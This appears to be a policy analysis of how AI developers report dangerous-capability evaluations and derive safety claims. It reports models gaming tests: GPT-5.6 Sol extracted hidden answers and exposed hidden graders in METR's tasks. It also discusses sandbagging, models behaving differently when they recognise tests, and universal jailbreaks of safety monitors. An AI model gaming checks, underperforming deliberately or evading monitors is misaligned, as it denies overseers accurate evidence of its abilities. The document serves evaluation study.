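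The same issue applies to the nine-percentage-point gap between o1 and o3 on the harder virology test, which amounts to only three of the test's 33 questions. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, each set would have needed about 225 questions to clearly distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Fewer may be enough when both models answer the same questions, because testers can then compare them question by question.

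The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and it becomes unreliable for very short tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. It also leaves out other sources of error. Running the same 33 questions ten times shows how much the model's answers vary between runs, but not how the model would do on a topic the questions missed. STREAM therefore requires developers to disclose the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

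Reporting only an average can also leave out the most important result. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs and scores 68.8% in its best one. The best run may be more relevant than the average if the concern is an attacker who can try repeatedly. In a related example, the average rises to 63.7% when testers give the model better supporting software, more time and several attempts at each question. An interval of 42% to 53% around the original average doesn't account for how much the score could rise under better testing conditions.

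Even a precise score applies only to the test that produced it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a harmful capability.

### Comparing the model with people

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was as good as a student or a specialist. Reed and colleagues looked up human experts' scores in other publications and added them to the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

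Their chart also has a flaw, which they acknowledge. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini took an easier, single-answer version, so part of its lead came from the format. STREAM requires developers to disclose such differences because readers would otherwise assume that the humans and the model had faced the same task.

Readers also need to know who the experts were. "Expert" could mean a doctoral student in a neighbouring field or a virologist with 28 years of experience. If a developer treats a score below the expert average as reassuring, a stronger panel makes that reassurance easier to obtain, while a panel that was tired, badly paid or answering questions outside its field makes it harder. The number of experts matters too, because a small panel gives a less precise average. In the standard's example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval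 from about 52% to 72%, so a developer could not claim that a model scoring 58% on the same test was clearly worse than the experts.

### The same virology test in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports a score of 58% on the virology test. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards, and the Mythos version gives vetted users more freedom in fields such as biology.

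Anthropic's reporting of this test has improved since its report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now includes 95% confidence intervals in its chart of the results. It also names the threat model, which is novices making a known weapon, and treats any score at or above the expert average of 22.1% as notable.

The company also disclosed that it had updated the way it runs the test, and it gave the scores of two earlier models under both methods:

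| Model | Older method | Updated method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not given | 58% |

Opus 5 scores higher under the older method, and Mythos 5 scores higher under the updated one. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and the table supports that view, since changing the method moved the scores by about as much as the gap between the models. In July 2026 Anthropic had judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. These scores neither support nor undermine that judgement. If Anthropic had published only the updated results, readers might have mistaken Mythos 5's four-point lead for evidence that the judgement was right.

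Other gaps that STREAM would have exposed in 2025 remain. Anthropic's account of the virology test doesn't include the number of questions, a sample question, or the number and qualifications of the experts. Anthropic calls the test "multiple-choice" without saying whether the model had to find one correct option or all of them, the detail that hid o3's improvement. It refers readers to earlier system cards for a fuller description, which saves space but would earn no credit under STREAM, and an older card may describe a method the company has since changed. Anthropic also writes in one place that it ran its evaluations on the final model, and in another that several scores on these tests came from an earlier version.

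Reports can also omit small details about a test's origin. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June and amended it two days later to credit the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, with a contribution to the virology test. STREAM requires developers to name the institutions behind a benchmark so that readers can judge their expertise and independence.

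In another test in the September card, the model tries to design DNA fragments that could be ordered from DNA manufacturers without alerting them and then assembled into a virus. Anthropic warns that the automated grader may reject designs that would work and pass some that would not, and it plans to retire the test. These disclosures show readers that the score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

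The virology score now has less influence on Anthropic's decisions than such scores once did. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections as a precaution, and it has said it did so because scores on its evaluations were rising. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average, but the company already assumes its recent models could help a novice make a known weapon. The open question is whether they could replace the specialists needed to develop a new one.

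For that threat, Anthropic used a test in which the model analyses and designs sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. It disclosed that 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology had taken the test since 2018. This baseline is far more informative than an unexplained expert average. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, argues that the comparison was unequal. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The reviewers compared the price of those tokens with researchers' wages and estimate that the people had two to ten times the resources. Cost is a crude measure of effort, but the reviewers could raise this objection only because Anthropic disclosed the limits for both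 the people and the model.

The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace such specialists. They are less comfortable with the evidence, most of which came from a small number of experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic published the scale and a chart showing each expert's rating as a separate dot. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a disagreement that an average would have hidden. The first version of STREAM was not designed for this kind of exercise, so a developer could meet every criterion for its virology benchmark and still explain very little about the evidence that determined its conclusion.

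## Which model was tested, under what conditions

A test score applies to one version of a model, tested with or without its safeguards, in particular software, and within some limit on attempts and computing power. Changing the set-up can move the score by more than the difference between two generations of models. If a developer leaves out any of these details, readers may think the model is safer or more dangerous than it is.

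### The version and its safeguards

A model's name doesn't always identify it. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while users of its coding product Codex kept the July versions under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for the new versions, distinguishes them by month. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final versions and disclosed that it had added no new training meant to improve cyber skills before launch. Without that statement, readers could not rule out that the model had gained abilities after the test and that its score was therefore too low. OpenAI did not run its self-improvement tests on the August models, reasoning that Sol had performed much like the July version on several general tests. Its self-improvement rating for the new model therefore depends partly on results from the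 old one.

Two copies of the same version can also differ. Companies often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which may weaken it, and testers who unknowingly use a weakened copy will underestimate the model. NIST's AI centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), disclosed in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it had tested a compressed copy of the Chinese model because Z.ai itself appeared to serve that version to users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the copy worked properly.

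Test results can mislead whether safeguards are on or off. Ordinary scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which can hide what the model can do. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge about biological threats, OpenAI therefore also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success. By that measure, both August models passed OpenAI's 80% warning level. Testing without safeguards exaggerates what ordinary users can reach, so it can overstate how much harm they could do.

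CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters off to measure their abilities, and with the filters on to measure how well they blocked misuse. The models still had their refusal training during the ability tests, so those scores may be somewhat low.

A comparison between two models is hard to interpret when the developer states whether safeguards were on for only one of them. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a new test, and that Astra did so in 0%. In that sentence, OpenAI doesn't specify whether Astra's safeguards were on. If they were, they could account for some of the improvement.

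### Attempts and budgets

In OpenAI's "cyber range" exercises, a model attacks a simulated computer network. It gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass about 56% of the time, and one that succeeds on 20% would pass about 97% of the time. A reader who didn't know the number of attempts could mistake a pass for reliable skill. Results can also vary by chance. On a scenario about evading a firewall, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. OpenAI's table doesn't include the number of successes, so readers can't tell whether Sol had lost an ability or was unlucky.

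OpenAI scores CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, by the model's average success on a single attempt, measured over three runs. It reasons that consistency matters more for an attacker who has to avoid detection. This average would understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. Either way of scoring, by single or repeated attempts, can be right, but an official has to know which one produced the number.

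The limit on how many tokens a model may use can also affect its score. CAISI capped each task on one software test, SWE-bench Verified, at 500,000 tokens, counting some kinds of token at a reduced rate. It warned that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in budget, instructions and supporting software. When a developer doesn't disclose the limit, a low score could mean that the model lacked the ability or that the testers stopped it too soon. A well-funded attacker could let the model run for longer.

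Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. OpenAI ran its August safety tests, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest setting available to users, because it resembles most use. It ran the capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores don't show how the model behaves at the setting used to measure its capabilities.

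### One model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

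In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well, since the first came from the "max" setting and the second from "high". ARC Prize published the full set:

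| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness changed the score by 36 points at "max" reasoning effort and by 45 at "high". Reasoning effort had a large effect in the Standard harness but almost no effect in the other. Because the effect of one condition depends on the others, readers can't correct for an undisclosed condition by adding a fixed number of points.

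OpenAI had complained about the Standard set-up two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

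ARC Prize kept the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a truly general intelligence should manage with it. However, OpenAI's customers get the two extra settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so an official who saw only the Standard score would underestimate what people can do with the product. Comparisons between companies would also be misleading if one company's model had a tailored harness and another's did not.

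News outlets made this mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. This is still a very large gain, but much of the remaining distance to 99.9% came from the harness software.

Tools and instructions can have similar effects. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs. It cautioned that those results reflect both the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no such help. Testing without tools can underestimate a model whose users will have them, while undisclosed tools make the model itself look more capable than it is. Even a short instruction can matter, as GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out an answer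 format Z.ai recommended.

### How testers count cheating

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work.

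The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In working time, the estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

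Each treatment has a different fault. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, so the estimate may be too low. Counting it as success credits the model with engineering work it avoided. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

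If METR had published only the figure from its usual method, readers would have had no reason to doubt it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement therefore doesn't depend on which of the three estimates is used.

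A developer can deal with the problem by defining cheating, explaining how testers looked for it and giving the score under each way of treating it. The rate of cheating also matters in itself, since an official might worry about a model that exploits forbidden shortcuts, whatever its engineering skill. But METR believes that this rate, too, can depend on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task.

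### Comparing scores over time

In the August system card, OpenAI cautions that scores in earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders, data and tests change. The warning appears in the section on disallowed content, such as graphic violence, and does not apply to the older scores in that section's own table. OpenAI's reasons could apply to many other tests.

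For the virology test, OpenAI gave the August models 350 questions in the harder format that SecureBio recommends. The 59% that o3 scored was on the single-answer version, so a newer model could score lower and still be better at virology than o3. OpenAI now also explains its warning level of 31%, which is close to the 78th-percentile score among 36 virologists.

A regulator that collected one score from each system card would get a series in which both the model and the test change. To separate the two effects, the developer has to run an older model under the new conditions, as Anthropic did when it changed its method for the virology test. This costs money and is impossible once the company no longer keeps the old model available. An independent body could also separate the effects, and CAISI estimates trends by combining the results of 35 models on 15 tests in one statistical model.

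### When a model recognises a test

Testing is useful only if a model behaves in the test much as it would in use. A model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, and behave differently. This mainly weakens reassuring results, because a model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave worse when it detects no sign of being checked. Bad behaviour in such a test is still evidence of a problem. A model could also do poorly on purpose in a dangerous-capability test, so a low score may not mean that it lacks the capability.

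Suppose testers watch 1,000 independent runs and see no misconduct. By a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of misconduct is about 3 divided by the number of runs, here 0.3%. If the model recognised the test in 900 of those runs, and if recognition changes its behaviour, only the other 100 runs are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper limit is then about 3%.

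Even that calculation depends on testers being able to tell which runs to exclude. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes, describes measuring such unspoken awareness as an open research problem. It advises evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses and to discuss how it affects the validity of the results.

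A useful report would give the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested, and compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest. It would also describe how testers searched for these mentions. If they used an automated scanner, readers need to know how often it agreed with human reviewers. Readers also need to know whether testers saw the model's full reasoning or only a summary, because a finding of no awareness means little if testers could not read the reasoning.

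METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about the test environment. It was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had avoided training on the model's written reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR said outsiders cannot determine whether this has happened through tests before release, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

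### Private, altered and worn-out tests

Even if developers fully reported their test conditions, officials would still be comparing results from different tests. Developers have a good reason to keep some tests private, because models may have seen public questions in training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a data company, built with NIST's centre. Scale's head of policy told the outlet that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the test rather than the subject.

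CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test can matter. The model scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, about 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, it scored 41.7%, 36 points behind GPT-5.5. Exposure to the public questions may explain part of the difference, but the tests also require different skills and had different budgets. Private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

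Developers also alter public tests. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but its scores are not comparable with those on the original version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44%, below the warning level of 54%, which OpenAI based on its own testing of 19 scientists with doctorates.

OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench because it had trouble adapting the rest to its systems. A model that solved 30 of the 34 would score 88%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 75% to 90%. In a third case, OpenAI chose 63 public hacking challenges partly because an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had rarely solved them. This keeps the test difficult but can exaggerate later progress, because some of those failures may have been bad luck and the same model would have succeeded on a second run. OpenAI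 disclosed all three choices, which readers could not have learned from the names of the tests alone.

Difficult tests soon become easy for new models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97% on those 63 challenges, and OpenAI describes the test as saturated. OpenAI had already introduced a new set of disallowed-content tests because models were scoring close to the maximum on the old one. Replacing a saturated test makes the results informative again, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

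### What standards bodies have issued

By late 2026 public bodies had produced a good deal of guidance on testing, most of it voluntary and some still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST's centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its newer documents use "SI", for super intelligence, where older ones used "AI".

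NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. In a separate publication, NIST proposed statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty of test scores and tested them on 22 models. Most recently, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring how much a model helps people do a task.

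| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing misuse risk | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | First public draft, comments until 31 March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published, no legal force |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring help to human users | First public draft, comments until 22 February 2027 |
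| International Network's guide | Automated tests by outside evaluators | Published July 2026, voluntary |

In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies, both focused on security, also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI system escapes its controls during training or evaluation, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. These practices may make tests safer to run, but they don't make the scores comparable.

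NIST has begun to run tests as well as write about them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would grade models on data that developers had not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that process images as well as text, so it won't immediately supply a common test for biological or cyber risk. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not compare a developer's tests with the framework.

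The international guide is the most widely shared of these documents. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as the first from a network made up of the European Union and institutes in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Under the guide, evaluators should document the safeguards, reasoning effort, provider and model version, and keep full logs. But it is written for outside evaluators rather than developers, and it omits some of the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. It excludes human uplift studies and attacks on safeguards, and leaves most questions about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, to other documents. It also excludes the interpretation of results.

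The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published recommendations on safety evaluations and capability assessments, but these are also voluntary.

The EU's AI Act goes further, obliging developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't specify those protocols, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards under it mainly for high-risk uses such as recruitment, not for dangerous-capability tests of frontier models. A code of practice fills part of the gap. According to the International Network, the code's third appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (flaws in the test didn't produce the result) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). Companies may choose whether to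 sign the code, but the Act requires them to evaluate their models either way.

### Whether to fix the methods now

Some of the evidence above is a reason not to prescribe tests yet. A regulator that had required OpenAI's 63 hacking challenges would already need to replace them, and rule-making is usually slower than model development. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models for a compulsory test. If the regulator specified a plain harness to keep comparisons fair, it might underestimate a model like Astra, which worked much better with its own software.

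The International Network also warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy for a machine to grade and away from the ones they care about. It recommends always using the same scoring rules for the models being compared, but allows evaluators to adapt prompts and settings when looking for a model's best performance. Its guide does not settle whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. If a law answered these questions now, a poor answer could be hard to change.

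A regulator can standardise reporting before it standardises testing. A developer can disclose the version, safeguards, harness, tools, attempts, budget and treatment of cheating for any test, including a new one. STREAM takes this approach for chemical and biological benchmarks. Much of the information already exists, because testers need it to repeat their own work. CAISI described its set-up for GLM-5.2 in only about two pages.

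Disclosing test conditions won't by itself make two scores comparable. If one company gives its model 16 attempts and another gives its model one, an official will know why the scores differ but not which model is more dangerous. The official could, however, ask the second company to repeat the test with 16 attempts, which nobody would know to ask if both companies had published only a percentage. Testers can also report results under more than one set of conditions from the start. ARC Prize has decided to publish labeled results from both harnesses, so that readers can use one score to compare companies and the other to see what a model does with its developer's own software.

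## From test score to safety claim

Even when an official knows exactly how a developer obtained a score, the developer still has to argue that the score means the model is safe enough to release. Developers often leave out part of this argument, usually the part that depends most on their own judgement.

### How OpenAI gets from a score to a release

The *Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's procedure for risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two risk levels, High and Critical, for each area of capability. For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance on an "indicative threshold", a score that would suggest a model may have reached one of these levels. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership. If a model has reached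 High, the group also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse the decision.

The framework leaves room for judgement at two points. The group may depart from the indicative thresholds after a "holistic" review of all the evidence, and OpenAI gives no figure for how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimised. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a coding model in February, shows how this works in practice. The table sets out its argument about cyberattacks.

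| Step | What OpenAI disclosed | What its written explanation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model passed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks and scored 90% on CVE-Bench | How much each result counted |
| Threshold | It met all three "canary thresholds" | The passing scores |
| Risk level | High, because OpenAI could not rule that level out | What evidence would have ruled it out or confirmed it |
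| Safeguards | Refusal training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts and identity checks | How well they had to work |
| Decision | Release, with the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized" | What finding would have stopped the release |

Readers can roughly estimate one of the passing scores. OpenAI wrote that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough for a High rating. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, that model scored 87% and the newer one scored 90%. If OpenAI based its judgement on that test, the threshold must lie between those scores. With 34 tasks run three times each, the gap is about three runs out of 102 and could easily be chance. The improvement was much larger on the simulated network attacks, of which the older model had passed eight, and readers can't tell which result settled the rating.

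The security company Irregular also tested the model and found a less consistent improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72% on finding and exploiting security flaws, while two older models scored 75% and 80%, although at least one of them ran in a different harness. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that did little to support its rating, but it did not explain how it weighed them.

The evidence on safeguards is more troubling. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past an automated monitor with universal jailbreaks, single methods that would work on all six sample requests. They found six complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. Britain's AISI developed another in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when testers could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI described its own testers' jailbreaks as "not blocking". It argued that such methods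 are hard to find, that their users would still face detection, and that it could fix known ones quickly. Trying a request 200 times does give a monitor many chances to detect the attempt. But OpenAI did not specify how many jailbreaks would have delayed the release, or how easy they would have to be. The full Safeguards Report, which is internal, may do so.

### High scores and reassuring conclusions

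In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. His main example was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability it would have classed as High. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered it nearly saturated, and it matched or beat the human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results pointed to a dangerous capability and certainly did not rule one out. OpenAI didn't explain why it had concluded otherwise or what result would have changed its mind.

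A rule-out threshold is a score, fixed in advance, below which the developer concludes that a dangerous capability is absent. If nobody could make a weapon without solving certain laboratory problems, a model that can't solve them can't guide a novice through the work. A model that can solve them might still be harmless, because making a weapon also takes other skills. OpenAI applies this logic to cyberattacks, treating excellent results on all three of its tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Once o3 had matched the experts, the biology tests could no longer show that it was below High, so OpenAI needed other evidence.

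OpenAI could have argued that written questions don't measure hands-on skill, so a model could outscore experts and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. That may well be true, but if so, the expert score was a poor threshold, and readers would need to know what evidence OpenAI relied on instead.

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at the other two companies. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help users through the key stages of making a weapon, but it published only the six multiple-choice scores that lacked a human baseline. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but it did not explain what most of those thresholds meant or which tests had decided its conclusion. It had earlier said that one biology test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger, but in the Claude 4 report it noted only that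 its models scored below the threshold on that test.

Sometimes a company's conclusion is correct even though its argument is bad. Meta had reported low scores on a set of cybersecurity tests, and other researchers then raised one score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but Meta could not have known this from its own results. He concedes that he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. He asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thinks would be easy.

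OpenAI's reports have improved only partly since then. For one biology test, the GPT-5.3-Codex card gives an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. That threshold now matters little, because OpenAI already treats its recent models as High in biology. OpenAI claims to have ruled out High for AI self-improvement, but its written explanation includes no passing score. OpenAI notes that the model performed close to its predecessor on one test and slightly worse on another, which supports the claim only if OpenAI was right that the predecessor was below High.

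### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

The developers' best reply is that they don't have to prove a capability before guarding against it. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic had taken the same approach to biological risk with Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, a few months after o3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent as its first system with the safeguards for High biological capability. A company that takes precautions whenever it is unsure will more often err by adding unnecessary safeguards than by omitting needed ones, and it doesn't have to wait for a slow and expensive human trial.

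This is a good answer to Stein-Perlman's complaint as long as the safeguards work. But OpenAI's explanation of why they were sufficient is no more precise than its explanation of the rating.

Precaution also becomes more expensive at higher levels. At High, OpenAI can add monitoring and keep selling the model, but at Critical its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm at Critical could therefore cost it far more. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the company's old rules, though he said he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His remarks appear in Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a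 watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. That pressure is a reason to want the company to commit to a threshold before it sees the results.

### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Both statements can be true because the threshold concerns replacing world-leading specialists, and a model could save a well-funded team months of work without doing that. The judgment therefore depends on how much help counts as replacement. To assess it, a reader would need to know which expert ratings, or what score on a design task, would have crossed the threshold.

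Outsiders have only partly been able to question this kind of judgement. For the later Mythos 5.1, reviewers were able to challenge Anthropic's comparison between the model and human candidates on an RNA design test because the company had published the limits for both. But they would have needed similar access to the model and to specialists to repeat the sessions in which experts worked with the model.

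Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5. A rating that can change in response to bad news is more informative than one that never changes. But the rise doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is the more dangerous model, because Anthropic had already raised its general estimate in August, after the cybersecurity incidents and before Opus 5.5. Outsiders can check whether a disclosed incident happened, but not whether it justified raising the rating by one step or two. For that, they would need to know what separates "low" from the next rating up and what the company would do differently at that higher rating.

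Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is more specific than an adjective, but applying it still requires a measure of progress, a starting rate and a minimum period. Anthropic would also have to separate the effect of its models from the effect of buying more computers or hiring more researchers. OpenAI uses a similar measure for its Critical level, one generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because nobody can confirm the acceleration until it has lasted for some time, so it adds an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist. Anthropic's task-based tests might have given a similar early warning, but they have saturated. The best remaining evidence, such as records of whether people or models did the work, is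 inside the company, so outside reviewers would need access to it.

Some critics think these verdicts mean little without a probability. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed five companies' frameworks and found none that stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or a process for estimating it. It also rewrote several sentences from the frameworks, inserting words such as "we believe" and "we assess", to show how easily a company can present its own estimate of a model as a fact. The essay recommends that companies publish estimates even if the numbers are guesses, as it says NASA and other mature organisations do.

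The versions they reviewed are now old, and the essay's premise that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster is controversial. But if a company published both its risk estimate and the most risk it would accept, it would have to explain itself if the estimate exceeded that limit, even if nobody could test the numbers. Under the present wording, a company can raise a rating from "very low" to "low" without anyone knowing whether it is near a limit.

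### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A precise threshold is of little use if people disagree about what it requires. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and critics soon accused the company of ignoring one of the requirements that came with that classification.

The framework contains a table of risks and the safeguards they require. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But OpenAI does include a condition in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, where it warns that a model might get around monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

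The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which in its view GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI had already made this point in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in later versions.

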